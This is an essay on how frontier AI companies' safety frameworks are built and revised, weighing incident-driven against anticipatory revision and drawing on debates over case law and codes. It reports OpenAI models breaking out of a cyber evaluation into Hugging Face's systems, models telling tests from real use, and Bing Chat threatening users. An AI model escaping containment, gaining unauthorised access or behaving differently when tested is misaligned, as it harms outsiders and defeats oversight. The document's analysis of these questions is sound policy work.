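# Revising AI safety frameworks before or after incidents

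## What AI safety frameworks are and what can prompt a revision

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a company that builds advanced AI models explains how it will handle catastrophic risks from them. It lists the dangerous abilities the company watches for and the protections it will add if a model turns out to have them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. Only very large harms count as catastrophic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

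Companies often revise their AI safety frameworks, and people disagree about when they should. Some think a company should wait until something has gone wrong, so that it can base the change on evidence of what failed. Others think it should revise beforehand, using forecasts, arguments and tests, because some failures may do too much harm for the company to wait and learn from them. Comparing these views requires knowing what a framework contains and what counts as something going wrong, which is not obvious.

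### Where frameworks came from

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September, and OpenAI followed with a "beta" version in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

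Most signatories were slow to publish a framework. The number of companies with one more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), which summarised an update to the International AI Safety Report. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also counts twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing by then, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

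Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to have one from January 2026. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 to meet this requirement.

### What a framework contains

A framework starts from a list of risks. In METR's comparison, the three most common are AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, AI that carries out or improves cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Some companies add others, such as large-scale manipulation or a model that deceives its developers. To list a risk, OpenAI explicitly requires a plausible path to severe harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and an outcome that nobody could have brought about with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, so the list consists of harms that are hard to fix afterwards.

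Nine of the twelve frameworks set one or more capability thresholds for each risk. A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. OpenAI uses two levels. "High" covers abilities that make an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" covers abilities that create a new kind of danger with no clear precedent.

Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold, and they are easy to do badly. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may look harmless until someone finds a way around the refusals, so OpenAI aims to test versions that almost never refuse, with the best available tools attached. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model can also gain abilities after training as people find better ways to use it. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore allowed for a new full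 assessment after six months of such improvements, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power.

The next part of a framework is its safeguards, the measures that lower the risk. Some restrict what users can get from a model, such as filters that block misuse. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, eleven describe security for the weights, and eight set conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

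Someone also has to make the decisions under a framework. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. At Cohere, the chief scientist makes the final decision on a product's safety. Changes to the framework itself can follow a different process. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that frameworks still sometimes lack clear decision authority.

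### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks work mainly through if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard if a stated capability appears. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry applies if a model can meaningfully help a novice (someone with only basic relevant training) make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then secure the model to a set standard, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to the public.

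OpenAI's staff first write down how the harm could come about and which ability would make it possible. They then build tests for that ability, run them on each new model that might plausibly have it, and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group. If a model has crossed the threshold, the company delays the release until it judges the safeguards sufficient. The company debates what a dangerous model would require before it has one, and a test result can trigger the commitment without anyone having been hurt.

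The "then" part of an if-then commitment may specify little. When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, it had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to halt further development until it had. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template with blanks for companies to fill in, commits a company more firmly to stop development if it cannot confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its evaluations. Most real commitments are looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the twelve published policies, found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every best practice its peers already use would score 54% on the assessment, three times the current median.

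### Incidents, near misses and test results

An *incident* is an event outside the limits of a planned test in which an AI system, or someone using it, caused real harm or gained unauthorised access. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A *test result* is what a company learns from an evaluation that stayed within its limits.

Suppose a company asks a model to break into a simulated network on an isolated machine. If the model succeeds, that is a test result, even if it is alarming. If the model also finds a hole in the isolation and reaches the internet, but an engineer cuts the connection before it accesses anything, that is a near miss. If it gets into a stranger's server, that is an incident. The model may be equally capable in all three cases, but they differ in whether the company's own controls held, and a test result alone often provides little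 evidence about that.

An *incident-driven revision* is a change a company makes to its framework because of an incident or near miss. An *anticipatory revision* is one it makes because of a forecast, argument or test result, before any related incident. OpenAI's framework allows for both. In it, OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information and adds that some safeguards may have to guard against harms that have never happened. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the 2025 version relies too much on waiting, since it deals with unknown risks by revising once they become known. The critic writes, "You need to be tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems."

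### Two questions for every revision

Revisions differ in what prompted them and in whether they tightened, loosened or only clarified the framework. The table lists eight possible prompts. Several of the examples come from clauses that METR collected.

| Prompt | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incident | xAI may review a harmful event afterwards and change its risk practices | Incident-driven |
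| Near miss | A model escapes its test environment and staff stop it in time | Incident-driven |
| Test result | G42 promises to add a more advanced threshold once a model reaches the current one | Anticipatory |
| Forecast or argument | OpenAI revised in 2025 partly because it expected much more capable models soon | Anticipatory |
| Compliance lapse | Google DeepMind will revise early if it has reason to think its adherence has broken down | Neither |
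| New law | Anthropic wrote its compliance framework for SB 53 | Neither |
| Competitor | OpenAI adopted reports that parallel Anthropic's | Neither |
| Unclear wording | Staff read a threshold in two ways and the company rewrites it | Neither |

The "neither" rows matter because readers could easily credit them to one side. A company that adds a chapter because a statute requires it has shown neither foresight nor an ability to learn from accidents, although the legislators may have shown foresight.

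A revision made before an incident can loosen a framework as well as tighten it. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reserves the right to loosen its framework by raising its thresholds if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe. Microsoft likewise expects that better science may add requirements or remove them.

A single revision can also add some obligations and remove others. In 2025 OpenAI adopted formal reports on its safeguards, but in the same document it moved two kinds of model autonomy out of full tracking and into a research category with no thresholds of its own. One overall verdict hides most of what changed, so it is better to judge each clause by what the company must now do, or no longer has to do. Length is a poor guide to how strict a framework is, because a company can double it while weakening its commitments from "will" to "may".

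### Three hard cases

A planned test can cause an incident by harming an outsider. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported a security breach. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI then identified the cause as its own unreleased models, whose hacking abilities it had been testing. The breach counts as an incident because Hugging Face was not part of the planned test and nobody had authorised the access the models gained. What the evaluation showed about the models' skill inside the test environment is still a test result, so one exercise can produce both an incident and a test result that prompt a revision.

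Suppose another developer had tightened its own rules after reading about the Hugging Face incident. It has had no incident itself, but it treats the news as evidence of what its own models might do. The revision still counts as incident-driven, because the definition includes incidents at other companies. Google DeepMind's framework provides for this sort of learning by including information from industry forums in its reviews. The "competitor" prompt covers a rival's policies or products rather than its incidents. If the developer instead argues by analogy from a hacking incident to new rules on biological weapons, the revision is anticipatory, because no related incident has occurred.

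*A model crosses an existing threshold.* OpenAI's April 2025 framework describes a Critical level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that its Astra model was the first to reach this level. Reaching it did not revise the framework. OpenAI had anticipated the capability when it wrote the threshold, and in 2026 it only had to do what it had promised, so whether it did is a question of compliance. If OpenAI rewrites the threshold in response, that is a new revision prompted by a test result. Whether the revision loosens or tightens the threshold deserves close attention, because a company has most to gain from moving a threshold when one of its models has just crossed it.

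Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could catch up. Pausing releases is a large step, but it does not by itself change the text of the company's safety framework.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Companies usually explain their revisions, and these explanations are evidence, but companies have a stake in how the revisions look. A company may prefer to present a change as foresight when an embarrassing failure forced it, or as a response to new science when a competitor's upcoming launch prompted it. Often a revision has several causes, and nobody inside the company could say which was decisive.

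OpenAI's announcement of August 2026 shows the difficulty. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cited the Hugging Face incident, the early evidence about Astra and the company's rapid internal progress, and promised to develop the Preparedness Framework further. The stated prompts therefore included both an incident and a test result. OpenAI also wrote that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of models with tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, said more bluntly that nobody was monitoring the model that broke out, because OpenAI had underestimated it. The accounts are compatible, but only Constantin's makes it clear that a specific misjudgement lay behind the new rules.

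Dates help to check such accounts. They can rule out an incident as the cause of a revision that came out before it, but they are much weaker evidence that an incident caused a revision that came out afterward. If a company revises every *T* months and an incident happens at a random moment, the chance that a revision follows within *w* months by coincidence is *w*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. For a company that revises once a year, the chance of a revision within two months is one in six. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and at that pace a revision would closely follow almost any incident. Practice can also change before the text does. By the time OpenAI announced that it would develop its framework, it had already imposed stricter isolation and monitoring on its research, so anyone who looked only at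 the framework's publication dates would place the response too late.

A redline, which compares the old and new text word by word, is the best evidence of whether a revision strengthened or weakened a framework. Readers can also use it to check a company's stated reason for the revision. If the company cites a hacking incident but changed only its rules on biology, its explanation is incomplete. Readers can make these comparisons only if old versions remain available, which is why METR's template includes a public change log with links to them. A redline can't show a company's motive, and if the old commitment was vague, it may not show whether the new one is weaker.

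Outside reporting can supply what a company leaves out if the reporter has independent facts. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, relays OpenAI's finding about Astra and does not independently confirm it. The Financial Times reported new information, that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. But OpenAI disputed the story and said that the team remained, according to an update Constantin (2026) made to *OpenAI preparedness team* a day after publishing it.

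## The case for waiting for incidents and the case for writing rules first

Both sides of this dispute start from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the report with guidance from more than 100 experts, explain that acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm, and they recommend neither course.

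Most people who argue about whether to write rules before or after incidents have laws in mind, not companies' own frameworks. Their arguments largely apply to frameworks too, except that objections about liberty count for less against revising a framework before an incident than against passing a law before one. A law restricts people who may reject the reasons for it, whereas a company that tightens its framework mainly restricts itself.

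### The case for waiting

Supporters of waiting argue that nobody can describe the dangers of a new technology well until people are using it. They expect that the first failures will probably be small, that companies will learn from them, and that rules written sooner would do more harm than good. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay which argues that AI will spread through society much as earlier technologies did. Politicians and investors have argued it more briefly. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new rules until researchers understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer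 systems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell collect and criticise such statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025).

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that early rules will address the right risks, because those risks depend on how people end up using AI. A regulator might class all of insurance as high-risk, for instance, although one insurer's system decides claims and another's only reads scanned forms. They also distrust numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

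But a safeguard can be useful even if the forecast behind it was wrong. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of frameworks, points out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that many threats call for the same protections. A company that secures its model weights for fear of biological weapons also makes it harder to steal a model that is good at hacking. This argument for writing rules first is stronger for general protections than for specific thresholds, and Karnofsky also warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two.

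OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some support to both sides, because the company foresaw what a model might do better than it foresaw where its own controls would fail. It had written its threshold for Critical hacking ability more than a year before it had to consider whether Astra met it, but its monitoring of its unreleased models had gaps when the Hugging Face breach happened.

The next premise is that early incidents will be small. Organisations usually give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this habit to filter out dangerous systems. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted a similar system with consequential decisions. OpenAI has long made a related case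 for "iterative deployment", releasing models in steps so that the company and the public can learn from each before a stronger one arrives.

This filter works only if systems that would fail badly later also fail visibly early. A model that recognises a test might behave well until the stakes are high, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internals, and that other defences remain if the model still deceives them.

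Misuse is harder for Kapoor and Narayanan to answer, because attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. They accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), and they do not expect the transition to be smooth by default. They propose building resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, governments could help schools and hospitals find flaws in their software, or screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. So even the best-known opponents of early restrictions want a good deal of work done before the harm arrives, most of it outside the AI companies.

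A record without disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would survive nine flights 39% of the time, since 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. With AI, the chance of disaster also changes as models improve. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. If past incidents were small because past models were weak, they are little guide to the risks of stronger ones. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection to their wider argument. It argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies.

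Still, the Hugging Face breach went roughly as supporters of waiting would expect: it was serious enough to get people's attention but was not a catastrophe. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "watershed moment" because it previewed what typical attackers will soon be able to do. He has an interest in presenting the breach as a useful lesson, but other organisations did get a warning before facing such attacks themselves. Some dangers may come without such a warning. A model that is good at hacking may well break into one server before it breaks into a thousand, whereas the first successful release of an engineered pathogen could already be a catastrophe.

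Waiting also requires companies to learn from what goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think whether companies do so depends on the industry. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is much harder to trace. They concede that market forces in that industry were arguably insufficient and that regulators acted too slowly. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

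Kolt (2024), writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, is more pessimistic because AI companies are under heavy pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause. A company may also keep what it learns to itself. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause, according to Casper and colleagues. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two newer examples of the risk of underreporting: a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both happened before the Hugging Face breach but came to light only after it.

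Public counts of incidents do not show whether companies are learning. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's finding that documented AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more attention from journalists. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, which are selective. They support compulsory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. This is a significant concession, because it means that learning from incidents depends on having some rules in place beforehand.

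Finally, premature rules can do harm. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes a similar argument about hacking. Defenders can use a strong model to fix flaws before attackers find them, while attackers can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Restricting a closed model might therefore hurt defenders more than attackers. Premature rules can also lack credibility. Narayanan and Kapoor say many scholars opposed the California bill because its justification convinced only people who already shared its assumptions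 about AI.

Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the evidence. If a government wrongly requires a harmless model to be registered, the main downside is some paperwork.

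I find this distinction useful for frameworks, which contain both kinds of rule.

An evaluation takes only time and money, while a delayed release keeps a product from people who would benefit. The argument that rules are burdensome therefore applies mainly to the "then" half of an if-then commitment, and hardly to early testing.

### The case for writing rules first

The argument for writing rules first is that some harms are too large or too permanent to wait for and learn from. The evidence needed to prevent them comes late, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Agreement also gets harder once money depends on what is decided.

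Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. According to one comment published with the statement, people can manage the risks only if they build these tools "before we need them".

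A possible catastrophe is not enough to justify a rule, since people can imagine one for almost any technology. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. Supporters of writing rules first can reply that tests now provide some of that justification. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra.

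However, being unable to rule out a risk falls far short of showing that it exists. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model cannot simply provide. How much proof to demand depends on how severe and permanent the harm would be, a trade-off that economists have modelled formally.

Casper and colleagues focus on where the evidence comes from. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what they can measure, so subtle or unprecedented harms get less attention. Much of the research also comes from the industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Companies also have a legal incentive not to write dangers down, because opposing lawyers may later use the documents in court. Anyone who waits for evidence under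 these conditions may therefore go a long time without learning that something is wrong.

The paper compares this with the tobacco industry, which used calls for more research to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that those demanding evidence about AI are doing so, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating their opponents as a single bloc. Companies also disclose some worrying results. OpenAI published its result about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion, though outsiders learned of it because OpenAI chose to tell them.

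Casper and colleagues propose 15 process measures to make such disclosure less optional, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the European Union had nine of these fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute. Critics may worry that the disclosures would lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

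The last premise concerns timing. Before a model reaches a threshold, nobody knows exactly which company a rule will hurt or how much it will cost. Karnofsky argues that if-then commitments can appeal both to people who expect dangerous abilities soon and to people who expect them much later or never. The second group gives up little by signing, since they expect the promise to require little beyond testing. *Radical Optionality*, a policy paper on governing AI under uncertainty, argues that governments need years to build the necessary institutions and so cannot wait for transformative AI to arrive before they start.

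Companies may find it hard to keep a promise that was easy to make. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI appeared to behave deceptively. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met all the imagined conditions, and calls for a pause. Perhaps those conditions would have been badly chosen, which would support waiting. Or perhaps people lower their standards as models get closer to meeting each condition. Since nobody actually made the promises, we can't tell from this example which explanation is right. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and thought that regulation would eventually have to back them. He later joined Anthropic and in 2026 defended changes to its commitments.

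### Positions in between

Karnofsky's if-then commitments are a compromise between acting now and waiting. The conditions that trigger safeguards can be specific. His example is a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Safeguards apply if a model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

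Testing whether a model has reached a capability threshold is much harder than writing the threshold down. The ideal experiment would ask volunteers to make real weapons with and without the model's help, which nobody can do. Researchers could have volunteers work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 just asked models questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on such questions is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well might be dangerous or might only be good at answering questions. As models improve, their results on easy tests stop being reassuring before they prove danger, and companies end up saying that they "cannot rule out" a capability.

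Karnofsky called if-then commitments "experimenting and prototyping". In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he recommended that companies release risk management practices early and improve them repeatedly, as they do with products. He also thought that for harms that build up through many small incidents, noticing and reacting might work better than making commitments in advance.

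Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan, set a different condition in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), which is that the more a policy commits a government, the better the evidence for the risk should be. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published by a group of twenty in *Science* in 2025, developed this position. In the 2024 article, Bommasani and colleagues call for research on the risk that AI adds and for a blueprint matching policy responses to different conditions in society. Casper and colleagues find these goals easy to agree with but too vague to act on, because nobody could say when researchers had met them. They also object that five of the seventeen authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. The article later included a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. The two groups disagree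 less in practice than this exchange suggests, since Bommasani and colleagues also support evaluations, monitoring and incident reporting.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, gives experience a larger role. In it, OpenAI asks governments to establish safeguards that already have consensus, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI becomes more capable. The proposal draws directly on the Hugging Face breach. Safeguards that everyone accepts are quick to adopt, but starting with them may leave out whatever companies find most costly. The proposal also calls for strengthening rules but not for removing those that turn out to be useless, which Narayanan and Kapoor see as a danger of acting early.

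Fauchet (2026) reports in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed a firmer approach. Developers would agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. They would have to show progress on safety before going further, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Fauchet supports limits but expects any standard to need revisiting within a year or two, so even this plan would need a good method of revision.

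### The factual questions

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

1. How often have rules written in advance described the danger that actually arrived? Frequent misses would favour waiting, unless the rules still helped by accident.
2. Do smaller incidents usually come before catastrophic ones, and do people recognise them as warnings at the time?
3. After an incident, do companies fix the wider weakness or only the particular fault, and do the changes last?
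4. How much of what companies know about incidents and test results reaches outsiders, and how soon?
5. What do early rules cost in lost benefits, and how easily can a company or government remove one that was a mistake?
6. Which harms can people repair afterwards, and which would be permanent?
7. Do companies keep commitments they made in advance once a model meets the condition and keeping them becomes expensive?

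## What lawyers learned from judge-made law and written codes

Lawyers have argued for more than two centuries about whether to write rules in advance or develop them as disputes arise. In England and most of the United States, much of the law on contracts and accidents is case law, which judges make one decision at a time. France and Germany rely more on general codes that legislatures write in advance. Revising a safety framework after an incident is a little like setting a new precedent, and revising it before one is a little like adding an article to a code. The comparison is rough, but lawyers and economists have formally modeled both methods and measured how one body of case law changed over 35 years.

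### Bentham's dog and the German code

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, made the best-known attack on judge-made law in *Truth versus Ashhurst*. He wrote it in 1792, but it first appeared in print in 1823, according to Leslie Stephen's *Note on Bentham's Writings*. Bentham compared judges to a man training his dog: "you wait till he does it and then beat him". The dog learns the rule only from the beating. Bentham wanted a written code that people could read before they acted, and any change to it to be open and intelligible.

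Bentham's complaint was about fairness to the person punished, which applies poorly here because a company that writes its own framework can hardly say that the rules surprised it. When the company waits for an incident before adding a safeguard, somebody else is harmed. Hugging Face, for example, had done nothing wrong when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Bentham's demand for open and intelligible changes applies much better, since a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes.

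A similar dispute began in Germany in 1814. Napoleon's armies had imposed the French civil code on some German territories, while many others used a mixture of Roman law, church law and local custom. Anton Thibaut, a law professor at Heidelberg, called for a single code for all the German states, arguing that it would be clearer than the mixture and would help unite the country.

Friedrich Carl von Savigny, in *Of the Vocation of Our Age for Legislation and Jurisprudence* (1814), replied that law develops with the life of a people, as language does. He argued that no code could list every case, so its drafters would have to find the leading principles from which a judge could work out the rest, much as two sides of a triangle and the angle between them determine the whole figure. He thought the lawyers of his time did not understand these principles well enough, and that a premature code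 would preserve their mistakes. The Prussian code of 1794 had more than 19,000 provisions, yet judges still met cases it did not settle.

Savigny wanted scholars to put the existing law in order first, so his objection to a code was mostly about timing. He was not defending the judge-made law that Bentham criticized. Germany eventually adopted a civil code, which took effect in 1900, after one commission had published a draft, critics had attacked it and a second commission had revised it. Both sides can claim the result, because Thibaut's side got a national code and Savigny's followers had by then spent most of a century on the scholarship behind it.

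People who write capability thresholds today are closer to the lawyers of 1814 than to those of 1900, which is a reason to expect mistakes. It is a weaker reason to wait, because Germans without a national code still had the old law and courts to apply it, whereas a company that puts off a safeguard may have nothing in its place.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave case law its most influential modern defence in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973). He argued that nobody drafting a general scheme can gather all the knowledge scattered among the people who will live under it. A judge only has to decide which of two people's conflicting expectations was reasonable, given the rules and customs they already followed. Over many such decisions, he thought, the law comes to reflect knowledge that no single person has. But he accepted that case law can also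 develop badly and that a legislature then has to correct it, because judges feel bound to protect the expectations their earlier decisions created.

Hayek's argument supports learning from how people use AI, because users and attackers find uses that no drafter thought of. But his judges work from established customs, and there were none for containing a model that can break out of its test environment. OpenAI could learn from the first such case that its controls had failed, but it had little settled practice to draw on for building better ones.

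### What it costs to write a rule and to apply a standard

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) treats part of this old dispute as a problem about costs. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles what the law requires before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves that to a judge afterwards. Someone has to work out what speed is safe in either case, and Kaplow asks whether it costs less to do so before or after people act.

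He argues that a rule usually takes more work to create, because its author must study the problem and choose the answer in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because people who want to obey it have to predict what a judge will think, and the judge must then work out the answer for each case. The author does the work of writing only once, while the work of using the law recurs with every decision. Rules therefore take less work overall when conduct is frequent and much the same each time, while standards take less when it is rare or varied, since most of the detail in a rule would never apply.

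Suppose a company wants to control which outside testers may use an unreleased model. A detailed rule takes 600 hours of staff time to write and 2 hours to apply to each request. A standard, "allow access where the risk is acceptable", takes 40 hours to write and 30 hours to apply to each request. The rule takes 560 more hours to write but saves 28 hours on each request, so the two take the same total time at 560 ÷ 28 = 20 requests. For 5 requests, the standard takes 190 hours in total and the rule takes 610, while for 100 requests the standard takes 3,040 hours and the rule takes 800.

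Now suppose the requests vary, so that the rule gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and each mistake takes 100 hours to fix. If staff who apply the standard make no such mistakes, the rule saves only 18 hours per request, and the company needs 32 requests before the rule saves time overall. If the rule is wrong three times in ten, it never saves time overall. The company could write a separate rule for each type of request, but then it would need enough requests of each type to justify the work.

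Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily learn what that is, so a rule can prevent harm that a standard would only address afterwards. Preventing harm can matter more than saving staff time. If staff working from the vague standard might admit a dangerous tester, and the damage would be equivalent to 100,000 hours of work, then a rule that lowers the chance of this by one percentage point is worth 1,000 hours per request. The first request alone would justify the time spent writing the rule. So a rule for a rare event can still be worth writing if the harm is large enough and its author knows what to require.

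Kaplow argues that the common complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct may be a complaint about crude laws. A rule can be detailed, and a judge can apply a standard crudely, so a fair comparison would match a rule and a standard of similar complexity.

His distinction also shows that a framework written early can still leave most of the hard decisions for later, when delaying a release would be expensive. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether a model can "meaningfully" help a novice. The company wrote those words in advance, but somebody has to decide what they require after the test results arrive. METR's template is much closer to a rule because it sets a four-week limit for confirming adequate security.

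Another problem is that Kaplow's comparison treats compliance costs as public, when in practice a company knows its own costs much better than an outsider does. Under a standard, the company can exaggerate the cost of a safeguard to argue that a weaker one is reasonable, which is harder to do under a fixed rule.

### Why case law might improve over time

Hayek's defence assumes that case law gets better as decisions accumulate. Economists have tried to explain how that could happen. They usually call a legal rule "efficient" if it gives the people it affects the largest total benefit, whoever receives it. Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic study of law, argued in 1973 that judges favour efficient rules because they are insulated from most other pressures. Paul Rubin (1998), in *Judge Made Law*, notes that economists found this unconvincing because it depends on judges happening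 to prefer efficiency.

Rubin had offered a different mechanism in 1977, based on how litigants choose between settling and going to court. People settle most disputes out of court, and only the cases that reach a judge can change the law. A rule might cost railways 100 a year and benefit farmers by 60. A railway that settles with one farmer still faces the rule when the next one sues, so it has reason to keep going to court until a judge changes it. If the rule cost railways 60 and benefited farmers by 100, the railways would have less to gain from a fight and the farmers more to defend. Courts therefore review bad rules more often than good ones.

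The mechanism requires both sides to care about future cases. *Litigation, Judicial Path-Dependence, and Legal Change*, a later paper on the same models, distinguishes three possibilities Rubin considered. If both sides expect similar disputes in future, the pressure is toward efficient rules. If only one side does, the pressure is toward rules that favor that side. If neither does, hardly anyone has a reason to pay for a change that will mostly help strangers, so a bad rule can survive.

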